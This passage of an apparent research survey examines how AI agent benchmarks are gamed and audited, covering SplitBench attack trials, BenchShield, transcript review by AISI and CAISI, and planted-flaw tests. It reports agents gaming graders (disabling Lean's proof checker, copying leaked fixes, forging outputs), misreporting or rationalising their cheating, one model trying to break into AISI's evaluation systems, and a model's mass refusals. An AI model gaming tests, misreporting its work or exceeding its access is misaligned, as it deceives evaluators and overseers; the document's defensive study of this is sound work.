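Houlamy and colleagues next told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a pass on each converted task without solving it. In one set of attempts, it had a description of SplitBench's design. In the other, it could also read the task's adapter and the Oracle's code, but not the expected answers. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, and the results exclude those 53.

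| Result of completed attacks | Design known | Grading code also known |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 of 139 (84%) | 126 of 168 (75%) |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Passed through an error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through weak original tests | 14 | 33 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed with public answers | 7 | 5 |

Weak original tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. In count-dataset-tokens, the agent must count the units of text in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test accepts a file that contains the right number anywhere, so one attacker wrote every number below ten million. In path-tracing, a one-pixel image was similar enough to the full picture to pass. The same folder of finished files also let an attacker pass fix-git again.

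The 47 passes came from 34 tasks, with 29 in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (43% of its converted tasks) and five in DeepSWE (4%). DeepSWE's tests may be harder to pass by accident because many of them, like the 109 ABS inputs, check a feature's behaviour in many different ways. Both percentages are minimums because they come from one model that made at most two completed attempts per task.

Hiding the grading code still helps, even though the design doesn't depend on secrecy. The attacker succeeded on 20 of the 34 tasks only when it could read the code.

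The two conversion errors were simple oversights. One conversion never tested the server that the agent had to set up. In the other, a chess task, a comment in the Oracle's code revealed the answer. The reviewing agent had approved both. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person read every conversion unless someone has run a full round of attacks.

The zero in the table is good evidence for the grading path, but the attackers' instructions ruled out escaping the container, raising their privileges and attacking the components that control network access. The researchers reviewed the network components' code and the container settings instead of testing them with attacks.

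The 25% of informed attacks that passed also can't be compared with the 63% that Zeng and colleagues measured for attackers who could read their hardened Terminal-Bench graders. Those attackers read the whole grader, presumably including its expected answers, and more than half of SplitBench's tasks came from the more robust DeepSWE. In a smaller trial that allows a closer comparison, SplitBench graded the same files from 71 attacks that had beaten the original graders, and rejected 55. However, the attackers had designed those files for the original graders and might have done better if they had been targeting SplitBench.

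### What a separate environment leaves open

SplitBench combines a separate environment with a separate verdict. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of the separate environment alone. For 419 episodes of reward hacking from Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench, they worked out whether each of six isolation measures would have made the agent's hack impossible.

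Running the grader in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure. The researchers sorted the weaknesses by what went wrong: the agent saw protected information, controlled something that belonged to the grader, sent undeclared files into the grading, or supplied the score itself. Separation blocked each kind of weakness in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. However, the researchers didn't rerun the agents, which might have looked for another route when one was blocked.

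Measures that take less work than full separation provide some of its benefit. Hiding the grader's files until the agent has finished stopped most of the leaks that full separation would stop. Running the agent without administrator rights prevented roughly half of both the leaks and the tampering. Blocking the network closed only 2% of the routes, but this share depends heavily on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are on GitHub, most of the cheating Jain found went through the web.

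None of the measures helped with what Zheng and colleagues call *fail-open handling*, where a grader treats a crash, a timeout or a missing result as a pass. For example, some DeepSWE tests crashed and still counted as passed. Isolation can't fix this because the mistake is in how the grader interprets a result, wherever it runs. SplitBench addresses this by counting crashes as fails.

The measures also failed when the grader accepted evidence that didn't mean what the benchmark's author intended. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. The agent submitted a patch that switched off Lean's proof checker and supplied an invalid proof. The rules allowed the patch to carry that setting into a separate grader, which applied the patch, rebuilt the project from scratch and gave full marks.

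In another task, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in the task's public code repository, converted them to the requested format and passed all ten tests. A second agent earned the same score by analysing the records. The grader could not determine from the two files which agent had done the analysis.

BenchShield is designed to distinguish such runs by recording what crosses each boundary, including the files that reach the grader and the network addresses the agent contacts. Specialised AI auditors then examine the parts that need judgement. BenchShield reached a verdict on 126 of 144 test runs and was right on 96% of those. A model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36% of the time. That is a surprisingly weak baseline, because 84 of the 144 runs were honest and a detector that never reported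 cheating would have been right 58% of the time. Reviewing transcripts may therefore add more to a secure harness than the 36% suggests.

### Work that SplitBench can't grade

Fourteen of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues couldn't convert were unsuitable by design. Some require a running service or process, but SplitBench copies only files. Others need special system privileges or leave their results outside the folders SplitBench captures.

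Four tasks set a speed target. The agent's code controls everything in the container where it runs, so a time measured there is no more reliable than a printed "pass". This gap matters because agents have repeatedly tampered with timing, as in o3's graphics-processor hack and the attacks on KernelBench.

Some converted tasks still have part of the old weakness. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that the rest of the project still works. Converting each test would have taken a lot of work, so 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions accept those results as the original test program reports them. An agent still has to produce the right values for the new feature, but it could break something else in the project and forge the report to hide it.

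Hiding answers inside the harness also doesn't protect them if they are already public. Twelve of the successful attacks used only answers that the model remembered or found online. Benchmark designers can prevent this by keeping the test inputs unpublished. Limiting network access gives only partial protection, because SplitBench controls which sites an agent can reach but not what it does on them.

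The three faked implementations produced correct outputs by improper means. One task asks the agent to add rolling statistics to narwhals, a data-processing library. The attacker's code instead passed each request to pandas, another library that already calculates these statistics. The Oracle received correct values and could not detect how the code had produced them. Only stricter tests could have rejected this work.

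A stronger sandbox wouldn't have stopped these attacks, or the `conftest.py` trick, because they all use access that the benchmark grants. But SplitBench depends on its containers keeping the agent inside, and isolation can fail. OpenAI reported that its models got around the controls on an internal evaluation in July 2026.

### Fewer patches and the same audits

A secure design can replace much of the repeated patching of the grading path. Banned file names, random markers around the test output and read-only folders are all ways to protect a verdict that the agent's code can still reach. If the verdict instead depends on values compared where that code can't reach, most of those patches become unnecessary.

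Maintainers can get part of this benefit quickly by turning on Harbor's separate mode, which takes a few lines in a task's settings file and works if Harbor can copy the task's result. Comparing values outside the container takes more work, but at about $10 per task it costs far less than the two hours of engineering time that reviewers spent on each suspect SWE-bench Pro task.

The tests still need auditing, by inspection and by attack. SplitBench accepts a file of ten million numbers because the original test does, and rearranging the containers won't fix that. Separation does make the results of an attack easier to act on. Excluding attacks that used public answers, weak tests explained 47 of the 52 successful attacks on SplitBench, so when an attack succeeds on a converted task, a maintainer can usually start with the task's own tests.

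## What can transcripts show after a run?

Even a secure grader checks only an agent's final result, while a transcript records how the agent reached it. The transcript may show that a failed agent refused the task or was missing a tool, or that a successful one found a leaked answer or took a shortcut the rules forbid.

### Refusals counted as fails

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) usually reports the share of tasks a model solves. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that such averages can hide important differences. In 2025, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts to see what its own pass rates did not show. The transcripts came from nine unnamed models that made ten attempts at each of 71 private cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden flag.

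The reviewers first read some failed runs from ten tasks. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts and searched them for features they had noticed while reading. One model, labelled B4, stood out because about 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 sent most of these apologies through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

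The harness had recorded all those attempts as ordinary failures. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

Other models gave up more gradually. Three of them stopped using their tools partway through and wrote long summaries or asked for help instead. Whenever a model sent a message without a tool call, the scaffold replied with a prompt to continue, and these exchanges used up the model's limited context window. Two other models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". A different prompt or scaffold might have improved these scores.

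AISI also used GPT-4.1 to look for particular statements in some of the transcripts. It was more reliable when given one message at a time than when given a whole transcript. Checking 90 failed runs for one statement cost about £30, so checking all 6,390 runs at that rate would cost around £2,100 per statement. A keyword search costs almost nothing, and it was enough to confirm B4's refusals.

### From a flag to a confirmed finding

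The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman work, built a more elaborate system to search its old logs for cheating. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025) describes the system. Three language models each receive the transcript, the original verdict, the intended solution and a list of the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark. The list gives examples of what counts and what doesn't, and has an "other" category for new kinds. Each model reports what it finds, with the message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. The system counts an average confidence of 5 or more as a detection.

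According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team started with criteria that flagged too much, such as every internet search or every passing solution that differed from the intended one. People read the flagged passages, and the team revised the criteria to exclude the false alarms. Starting with narrow criteria would have been riskier, because nobody checks a passage that no reviewer flags. The team also used disagreements among the three models to find unclear criteria.

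CAISI, AISI, METR and several other groups later combined their experience in a guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which covers the process from choosing a question to using the results. The guide uses Inspect Scout, free software with ready-made detectors for refusals and missing tools, which AISI introduces in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*.

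The guide's worked example is a refusal detector. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were phrased differently, so the researchers had a language model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. When they checked the model's labels, they noticed that some agents had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal.

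On 400 transcripts with human labels, the detector achieved an F1 score of 0.998 at telling refusals from other runs. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure with a maximum of 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Such a high score is believable for refusals, which are usually explicit. It gives little reason to expect the same accuracy for leaked answers, which reviewers may recognise only if they know how the task works. Dubois and colleagues recommend repeating the human check whenever the detector's model changes. They also want detectors to cite the relevant messages, since language models sometimes report things that a transcript doesn't contain.

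### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI sorted the cheating it found into its two categories, solution contamination and grader gaming. People confirmed every successful case.

| Benchmark | Category | What the agents did | Successful cases | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | Found a flag or walkthrough online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | At most 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | Read a later version of the code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
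| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | Passed the tests without a real fix | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Grader gaming | Caused the required effect by another route | Several models | 4.8% |

The overall shares don't show the differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini gamed the tests in 1% of its attempts, and CAISI found no such case in the other four models. In one of o4-mini's five cases, a bug was making a check in the program fail, and o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug.

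CVE-Bench had a higher rate because some of its graders checked only the effect of an attack. One task required the agent to send a specially written request that would put a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this. Several models found the same loopholes, so these cases are as much evidence about the tasks as about the models.

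Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the harness restores the tests before grading. Defences like this one therefore partly explain the low rate of successful cheating. A maintainer who looked only at successes might think the defence unnecessary and remove it.

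After the search, CAISI began running coding evaluations offline. Its cybersecurity evaluations still allow software installation and access to approved sites. It also rewrote its rules. The old CVE-Bench prompt limited agents to the files provided, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. In the new prompt, CAISI permits the download and warns that causing the required effect without exploiting the intended vulnerability will count as a failure. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the reviewing models.

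CAISI recommends that evaluators share transcripts, or at least describe their settings and how they reviewed the runs. SWE-bench already publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, so outsiders could check how much the Git-history leak had affected past results. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they were not. CAISI also wants benchmark developers to supply intended solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request so that models don't learn them in training.

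### Answers supplied by the scaffold

The people who enter an agent on a leaderboard can also cheat, and this may be hard to spot in a single transcript. An agent that starts with a correct answer might have learned it in training. But if it does this on dozens of tasks, and the answer always comes from a file that its scaffold provided, the people who entered it probably supplied the answers.

In *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces*, Stein and colleagues (2026) present Meerkat, a tool that searches many transcripts together. They found that the scaffolds of the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2 had supplied answers to the model. They also confirmed 28 cases in which models themselves cheated.

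Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes several scaffolds that gave agents forbidden help. QuantFlow's Pilot uploaded each task's tests when it set up the agent, which QuantFlow called an accident. ForgeCode begins a run by writing a file of notes for the agent, and in several runs those notes included a solution from the internet. OpenBlock's OB-1 contained encrypted solutions in its program. The maintainers removed Pilot and OB-1 from the leaderboard and changed the affected ForgeCode results to zero.

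Terminal-Bench uses "cheating" only for submitters who alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks. It calls a model's own use of a loophole "reward hacking". The distinction matters when deciding on a penalty, but either one makes the score wrong. A reviewer that looks only for suspicious actions by the model could miss cheating by a submitter, since a model that reads the notes its scaffold provides is doing nothing unusual.

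These discoveries came when the three entries already led the leaderboard, and anyone who had chosen an agent from it had relied on false scores. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run and has an agent check them all for reward hacking. This should catch more false passes before they affect anyone's decisions, but it won't find false fails such as B4's refusals, because it covers only passing runs.

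Even prompt detection doesn't settle what the score should be, as METR found with its three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What agents disclose about their own cheating

Asking an agent whether it had cheated would be much easier. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, tested this on five models that had attempted its cybersecurity tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or against the rules, and the agent takes it to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. Failed attempts count too. A language model reviewed the transcripts. AISI revised this reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified to estimate how many it missed.

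All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder, citing AISI's charts, reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs, chance could move a rate by about three percentage points in either direction. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three OpenAI models may have the same underlying rate.

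When AISI asked the models about their actions, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not much more helpful. Opus 4.7, which decides for itself when to reason, wrote none in 87% of the cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cheating cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

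A reviewer should therefore give more weight to the commands and their results, which the scaffold records, than to the agent's explanations. But the agent also influences that record. It can write a long program and run it with one short command, and the transcript will contain only what the program prints. Records made outside the agent's control, such as BenchShield's list of network addresses, can fill some of these gaps.

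In one case, a security alert revealed the cheating. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. As with the defective programming problems in *EVILGENIE*, the agent looked for another way to pass a task it couldn't pass honestly.

AISI reviews the transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes and knows of no successful cheating in them. It treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewing model may have missed some attempts.

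### How much reviewers miss

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, measured how often language models find benchmark flaws in transcripts. They wrote detectors for four kinds of flaw and ran each with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People then graded a sample of transcripts from up to five benchmarks for each flaw. The table gives the share of real cases that each model found, then the results when a flag from either model counts.

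| Flaw | Recall, GPT-5.4 | Recall, Sonnet 4.6 | Recall, either model | Precision, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% | 61% | 30% |
| Guessable answer | 93% | 44% | 93% | 58% |
| Broken tool | 74% | 17% | 78% | 15% |

Using both models finds more flaws, but for every type of flaw except guessable answers, most of the flags are then wrong. For broken tools, a person would have to read about seven flagged transcripts to find one real case. Many false alarms came from missing context. CORE-Bench, for example, leaves software uninstalled because installing it is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a fault. On CVE-Bench, the detectors flagged almost every transcript for leaked answers, probably because hacking tasks require agents to look for hidden information.

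Better instructions would probably help the detectors. Mohl and colleagues did not try to maximize performance, and CAISI found that its reviewers improved when they knew the intended solution. The figures are also imprecise because the graded sample contained only ten broken-tool cases. GPT-5.4's true recall on such cases could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The people who graded the transcripts could see the detectors' findings, which may have made the detectors look more accurate. Dubois and colleagues advise against showing graders a detector's findings.

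The detectors still found flaws that would be hard to catch by reading transcripts at random. One CORE-Bench task requires the agent to run three programs and report the label of an orange line in the resulting plot. The label is written in the plotting code, so GPT-5.4 read it there without running the programs. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 found a later commit in the Git history and copied the fix, including the programmer's comments. The maintainers had patched that leak in 2025, but the version that Mohl and colleagues ran evidently still had it.

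Transcripts don't reveal a loophole that no agent has exploited, or a mistake in grading code that the agent never sees. Auto Benchmark Audit reduces this problem by reading the task's files along with the transcripts. The detectors flagged more runs when the agent was trying to get around the task, so Mohl and colleagues suggest using them on agents instructed to cheat.

Longer runs make this harder. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analyse a single AI research task that produced almost 13 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The main agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and those agents produced 89% of the text. Their software, also called Transect, puts recorded events and a model's labels for each phase of work on one timeline, with links back to the transcript. A person can follow the outline of the run and then check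 the passages that matter.

A person still has to do that checking. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between several reviewing models doesn't show that a label is correct, because that requires comparing it with a known right answer. For example, CAISI's averaging of three reviewers reduces random errors but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that all three share.

### Flaws planted as a test

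One way to know whether an agent exploited a flaw is to plant the flaw and record every use of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, August 2026) does this with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It adds an `admin` folder to each container, holding the reference solution and the tests. A monitoring program records each time anything reads or changes those files. The grader checks that record after the run, so nobody has to interpret the transcript.

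Five models attempted every task once under each of five prompts, for 2,225 runs that cost about $2,500 in total. The first prompt was the original task. The other four added a warning, ranging from a vague request not to exploit vulnerabilities to an explicit ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read `admin` |
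|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic, since an evaluator can't name a flaw that nobody has found yet. This warning cut the rate by roughly half for four of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose by 12 points, but with one attempt per task, that could be chance. Its high rate under every prompt except the last two is much clearer.

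Among the agents that opened the files under the vague warning, half first opened them in the first quarter of the run. A reviewer with limited time might therefore start at the beginning of a transcript, at least when looking for leaked files.

Transcripts show exactly which files an agent opened, but not whether opening them was wrong. A note in the folder describes its contents but does not forbid reading them, so an agent that looked inside under the original prompt broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. An agent could also open the files by accident during a broad search of the working folder. The last two columns are better evidence of rule-breaking, although in one of those runs GLM-5.2 argued that it was allowed to execute the solution because the rule only prohibited reading it.

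The monitor also misses every exploit that doesn't involve the planted files, so it can't replace a transcript review, but it could help test one. Roth and colleagues published all the transcripts, so other researchers could give them to a reviewing model without the file records and count how many of the known cases it finds.

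## How much must an audit cover?

An audit can be thorough in one respect and leave large gaps in another. An auditor could inspect every task in a benchmark but never read the code that runs them all, or attack every task with a model too weak to find the flaws. Coverage therefore has at least four parts: the tasks, the grading code they share, the runs, and the models and scaffolds used as testers.

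### Shared code and individual tasks

An audit should check all of the shared grading code, because most of the flaws that Wang, Li and colleagues found with BenchJack affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Evaluation logic gaps were more common than isolation failures, but an attacker usually had to exploit the logic gaps case by case. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, a flaw in one task can change a score by at most 1.1 percentage points, while a flaw in the shared code could change it by up to 100. Reading the shared code once covers all 89 tasks, but an auditor who reads only the files of 30 tasks may miss that code entirely.

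A sound shared grader can still have weak spots on particular tasks. Of the 15 known exploits that Zhong and colleagues gathered for KernelBench, 11 attack the shared process that measures speed and correctness, and the other four depend on the problem. For example, the correct output on some problems is always close to zero, so a program that returns only zeros falls within the grader's tolerance.

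A random sample of tasks can show how common defects are, but a maintainer who wants to repair the defects has to examine every task, because a random 30 of 89 tasks will include any particular defective task only 34% of the time. A language model can review each task first, at about $0.60 per task, and people can then check its findings and a random sample of the tasks it judged sound.

### What a clean sample allows

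Suppose a reviewer examines *n* randomly chosen tasks and finds no defects. If a share *p* of the whole benchmark is defective, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that the sample leaves plausible, the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit checks a random sample of 30 tasks and finds no defects, up to about 10% of the benchmark could still plausibly be defective. Lowering that limit to 1% takes a clean sample of about 300 tasks. The limit is lower when the sample is a large part of a small benchmark. For example, if an audit of 30 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks found no defects, at most six of the 89 (7%) could plausibly be defective.

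The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every defect. Auto Benchmark Audit matched only two thirds of the known defects in Terminal-Bench 2. At that recall, inspecting 30 tasks is equivalent to inspecting 20 with perfect recall, and the upper bound rises from 10% to 15%. The tasks must also be chosen at random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified does not meet this condition, because it selected problems that o3 often failed.

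### Rare behaviour in runs

The same arithmetic applies to transcripts. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.3% of runs, a reviewer needs about 1,000 runs:

$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI had one run per model on each of 498 tasks. If a model shows a behaviour in 0.3% of runs, that sample has a 78% chance of including at least one case. A model with no cases could still show the behaviour in 0.6% of runs.

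A reviewer who misses some cases has to check more runs. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge transcripts of known exploits and of honest work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, but only 44% when it could read just the commands and their results. At the lower rate, the audit needs almost 2,300 runs instead of 1,000.

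Cheating is also easier to miss in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their reviewing model overlooked more of it in transcripts of over 100 messages, and the average transcript in their study had about 111. They added a keyword search partly to catch commands deep in a run, such as one at step 200 that looks for the flag file.

An audit also has to spread its runs across tasks. In CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks, so a thousand runs on one of the other tasks would have revealed none of them. Running an untried task is therefore usually more useful than repeating one.

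### Models and scaffolds as testers

The choice of attacker can more than double the number of tasks an audit finds hackable, and letting the attacker read the grader's code can raise it further. Zeng and colleagues gave three models three attempts each at exploiting the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, without hints or the grader's code. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 38 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 70 and Claude Opus 5 on 89. When the models could read the grader's code, each succeeded on at least 95% of the tasks. The researchers had chosen tasks that a weaker model could already hack, so these results don't show how common hackable tasks are in Terminal-Bench.

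More attempts by the same model help less than one might expect. Gemini succeeded in 23% of its attempts. If all tasks had been equally weak and the attempts independent, three attempts per task would have broken about 55% of the tasks. Gemini broke 37%, because its failures tended to fall on the same tasks. An auditor making three attempts per task may learn more by dividing them among different models.

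The choice of scaffold can also affect an audit's conclusions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that switching from OpenAI's Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. Giving the agents more time closed the gap. An auditor who used only Terminus 2 might conclude that a task was impossible when its time limit was just too short for that scaffold.

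### Estimating what two auditors missed

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many defects neither of them found. Suppose one finds 24 real defects, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's defects, which suggests that it finds about half of all defects. If its 20 are half, the total is 40:

$$N \approx \frac{24 \times 20}{12} = 40$$

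Together the auditors found 32 different defects, so about eight remain undetected. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

The calculation works only if one auditor finding a defect doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Auditors built on similar models often fail this condition because they learned from similar data, so they tend to notice the same obvious defects and overlook the same obscure ones. Their lists then overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. If the benchmark had 60 defects, independent auditors who found 24 and 20 of them would have about eight in common. Similar auditors might have 12 in common, which would give an estimate of 40.

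Zhong and colleagues expect models of the same generation to know similar exploits. They find this reassuring for defence, since an attacker from the same generation as the agent under test is unlikely to miss what that agent would try. But it is a problem for estimating the total number of exploits. Humans had discovered some of the exploits in their tests through creative leaps that the agents missed, and another similar agent might have missed them too.

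The detectors that Mohl and colleagues tested on transcripts allow a rough check of the formula. Of every 100 real cases of leaked answers, GPT-5.4 found 70 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42. Together they found 75, so both found 37 of the same cases. The formula estimates the total as 70 × 42 / 37, or about 79, which is 21 too few. For broken tools the estimate is nearly right, at 97, and for unclear answer formats it is too high, at 125. The samples were small, but they suggest that models from different companies can tend to miss the same cases for some kinds of defect and not for others.

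The two-auditor formula can give too high an estimate when the auditors look for different things. If one searches for false fails and the other for false passes, their lists will hardly overlap, however thorough they are. The formula therefore needs two auditors, such as a person and a language model, who look for the same kinds of error in different ways.

### Why the Terminal-Bench counts differ

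Audits of Terminal-Bench 2.0 can produce considerably different counts depending on the question and the method, even though all the audits in this table cover the same 89 tasks.

| Audit | What it counted | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | Tasks with defects that needed repair | 28 |
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | Tasks that agents exploited without seeing the grader | 14 |
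| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | The same | 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | The same | 47 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | Tasks passed by an exploit of the shared container | 89 |

The count of 28 doesn't conflict with the others because it mostly concerns tasks that marked good work as failing. Between 47 and 75 of the 89 tasks were defective, hackable or both, depending on how much the 28 defective tasks overlap with the 47 hackable ones. Roth and colleagues chose version 2.1 for their experiment partly because they expected its 28 revised tasks to leave fewer unknown exploits. The revisions probably did, but the effect may be small because few of them concerned false passes.

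The jump from 13 to 47 is harder to explain. Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. used the same three attackers and report the same 4,848 passing attempts, of which a judge classed 3,632 as hacks. They also began with the same tasks. The October paper gives 1,860 and the June paper 1,968, but the June paper counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in more than one benchmark. Both papers found 238 hackable tasks in SETA. The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, where the number of hackable tasks rose from 85 to 171.

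Better attackers can't explain this, because the attackers were the same. A more lenient judge should have changed the number of hacks, and probably the SETA count too. Double counting doesn't explain it either, because the April dataset has only 107 hackable tasks in the Terminal-Bench family even with every duplicate included. The October total of 409 hackable tasks across all five benchmarks is also higher than the 395 candidates from which Bercovich and colleagues confirmed their 331.

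The October count must therefore include tasks that weren't in the earlier confirmed set. Further attacks on the Terminal-Bench family could have added them while the old transcript total was left unchanged, or the researchers may have changed how they matched transcripts to tasks. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the increase, so it isn't evidence that the benchmark became easier to hack.

However, a count well above 13 is plausible. When Claude Opus 5.5 attacked the SplitBench versions of 68 Terminal-Bench tasks, it got past weak original tests on 29 of them. Opus 5.5 was newer and sometimes had the grading code, but unlike attackers on the original harness, it couldn't tamper with the verdict.

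### Why the Cybench rates differ

Published cheating rates for Cybench range from 0.3% to 37.1%, partly because they use different denominators.

| Audit | Cheated passes | Share of all runs | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 4 | 0.3% | Not reported |
| Meerkat | 16 | Not reported | 3.4% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline prompt | 78 | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| The same, standard prompt | 30 | 6.2% | 14.7% |
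| The same, severe prompt | 11 | 2.2% | 5.9% |

CAISI's rate is a share of all its logs, including those of failed runs. Calculated the same way, Kouremetis and colleagues' rate falls from 37.1% to 15.4% (78 cheated passes in 506 baseline runs). The different denominators therefore explain a factor of about 2.4 in the gap between the two rates, and a factor of about 50 remains. They explain none of the gap between Meerkat's 3.4% and the 37.1%, since both are shares of passes.

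The audits also differ in what they count as a cheated pass. CAISI counted solutions that an agent reached by cheating, and Meerkat's cases were mostly confirmed downloads of published solutions. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass with a sign of cheating in the transcript, such as a web search that named the challenge, even if the agent then solved the puzzle itself.

The paper's own results suggest that many agents could have passed without cheating. The 21 models with valid results under both prompts had 205 passes in total under the baseline prompt, which didn't mention cheating, and 204 under the standard prompt, which forbade it. Passes with signs of cheating fell from 75 to 30. GPT-5.4 had ten baseline passes, only two of them clean, and the paper describes its score as inflated fivefold. Under the standard prompt it passed 11 tasks, nine of them cleanly, so it could apparently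 solve far more than two. Even if none of the 30 remaining suspect passes was deserved, the models still had 174 clean passes under the standard prompt, so cheating would account for only about 31 of the 205 baseline passes, or 15%. This estimate is rough because each model attempted each task once per prompt, but 37.1% probably overstates how many passes depended on cheating.

Different tools may help explain the gap. CAISI's agents had to reach the web through general coding tools, while the later study by Kouremetis and colleagues provided search tools, and 161 of its 167 baseline cheating attempts used the web. The later study also used only Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks, while CAISI used all 40. A difference over explicit rules doesn't explain the gap, because neither NIST nor Kouremetis and colleagues require an agent to break a stated rule for its conduct to count as cheating.

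Differences between the models almost certainly explain part of the gap. CAISI found only o3 and GPT-5, two of the more recent models it tested, passing Cybench tasks with solutions from the web. Most of the 22 models in the later study were newer still. The Decoder reports that five recent models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on other cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. Those rates include failed attempts, but they make it unlikely that the high Cybench figures come only from a reviewer being too quick to flag cheating.

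Only DeepSeek R1-0528 appears in both CAISI's audit and the later one. CAISI saw it try to guess flags, but neither audit found that it had passed a task by cheating. This fits the idea that newer models account for much of the increase, but it is weak evidence. The later audit has only 69 runs of R1-0528, so it could miss a cheating rate of 4%, and the model passed just two of those runs.

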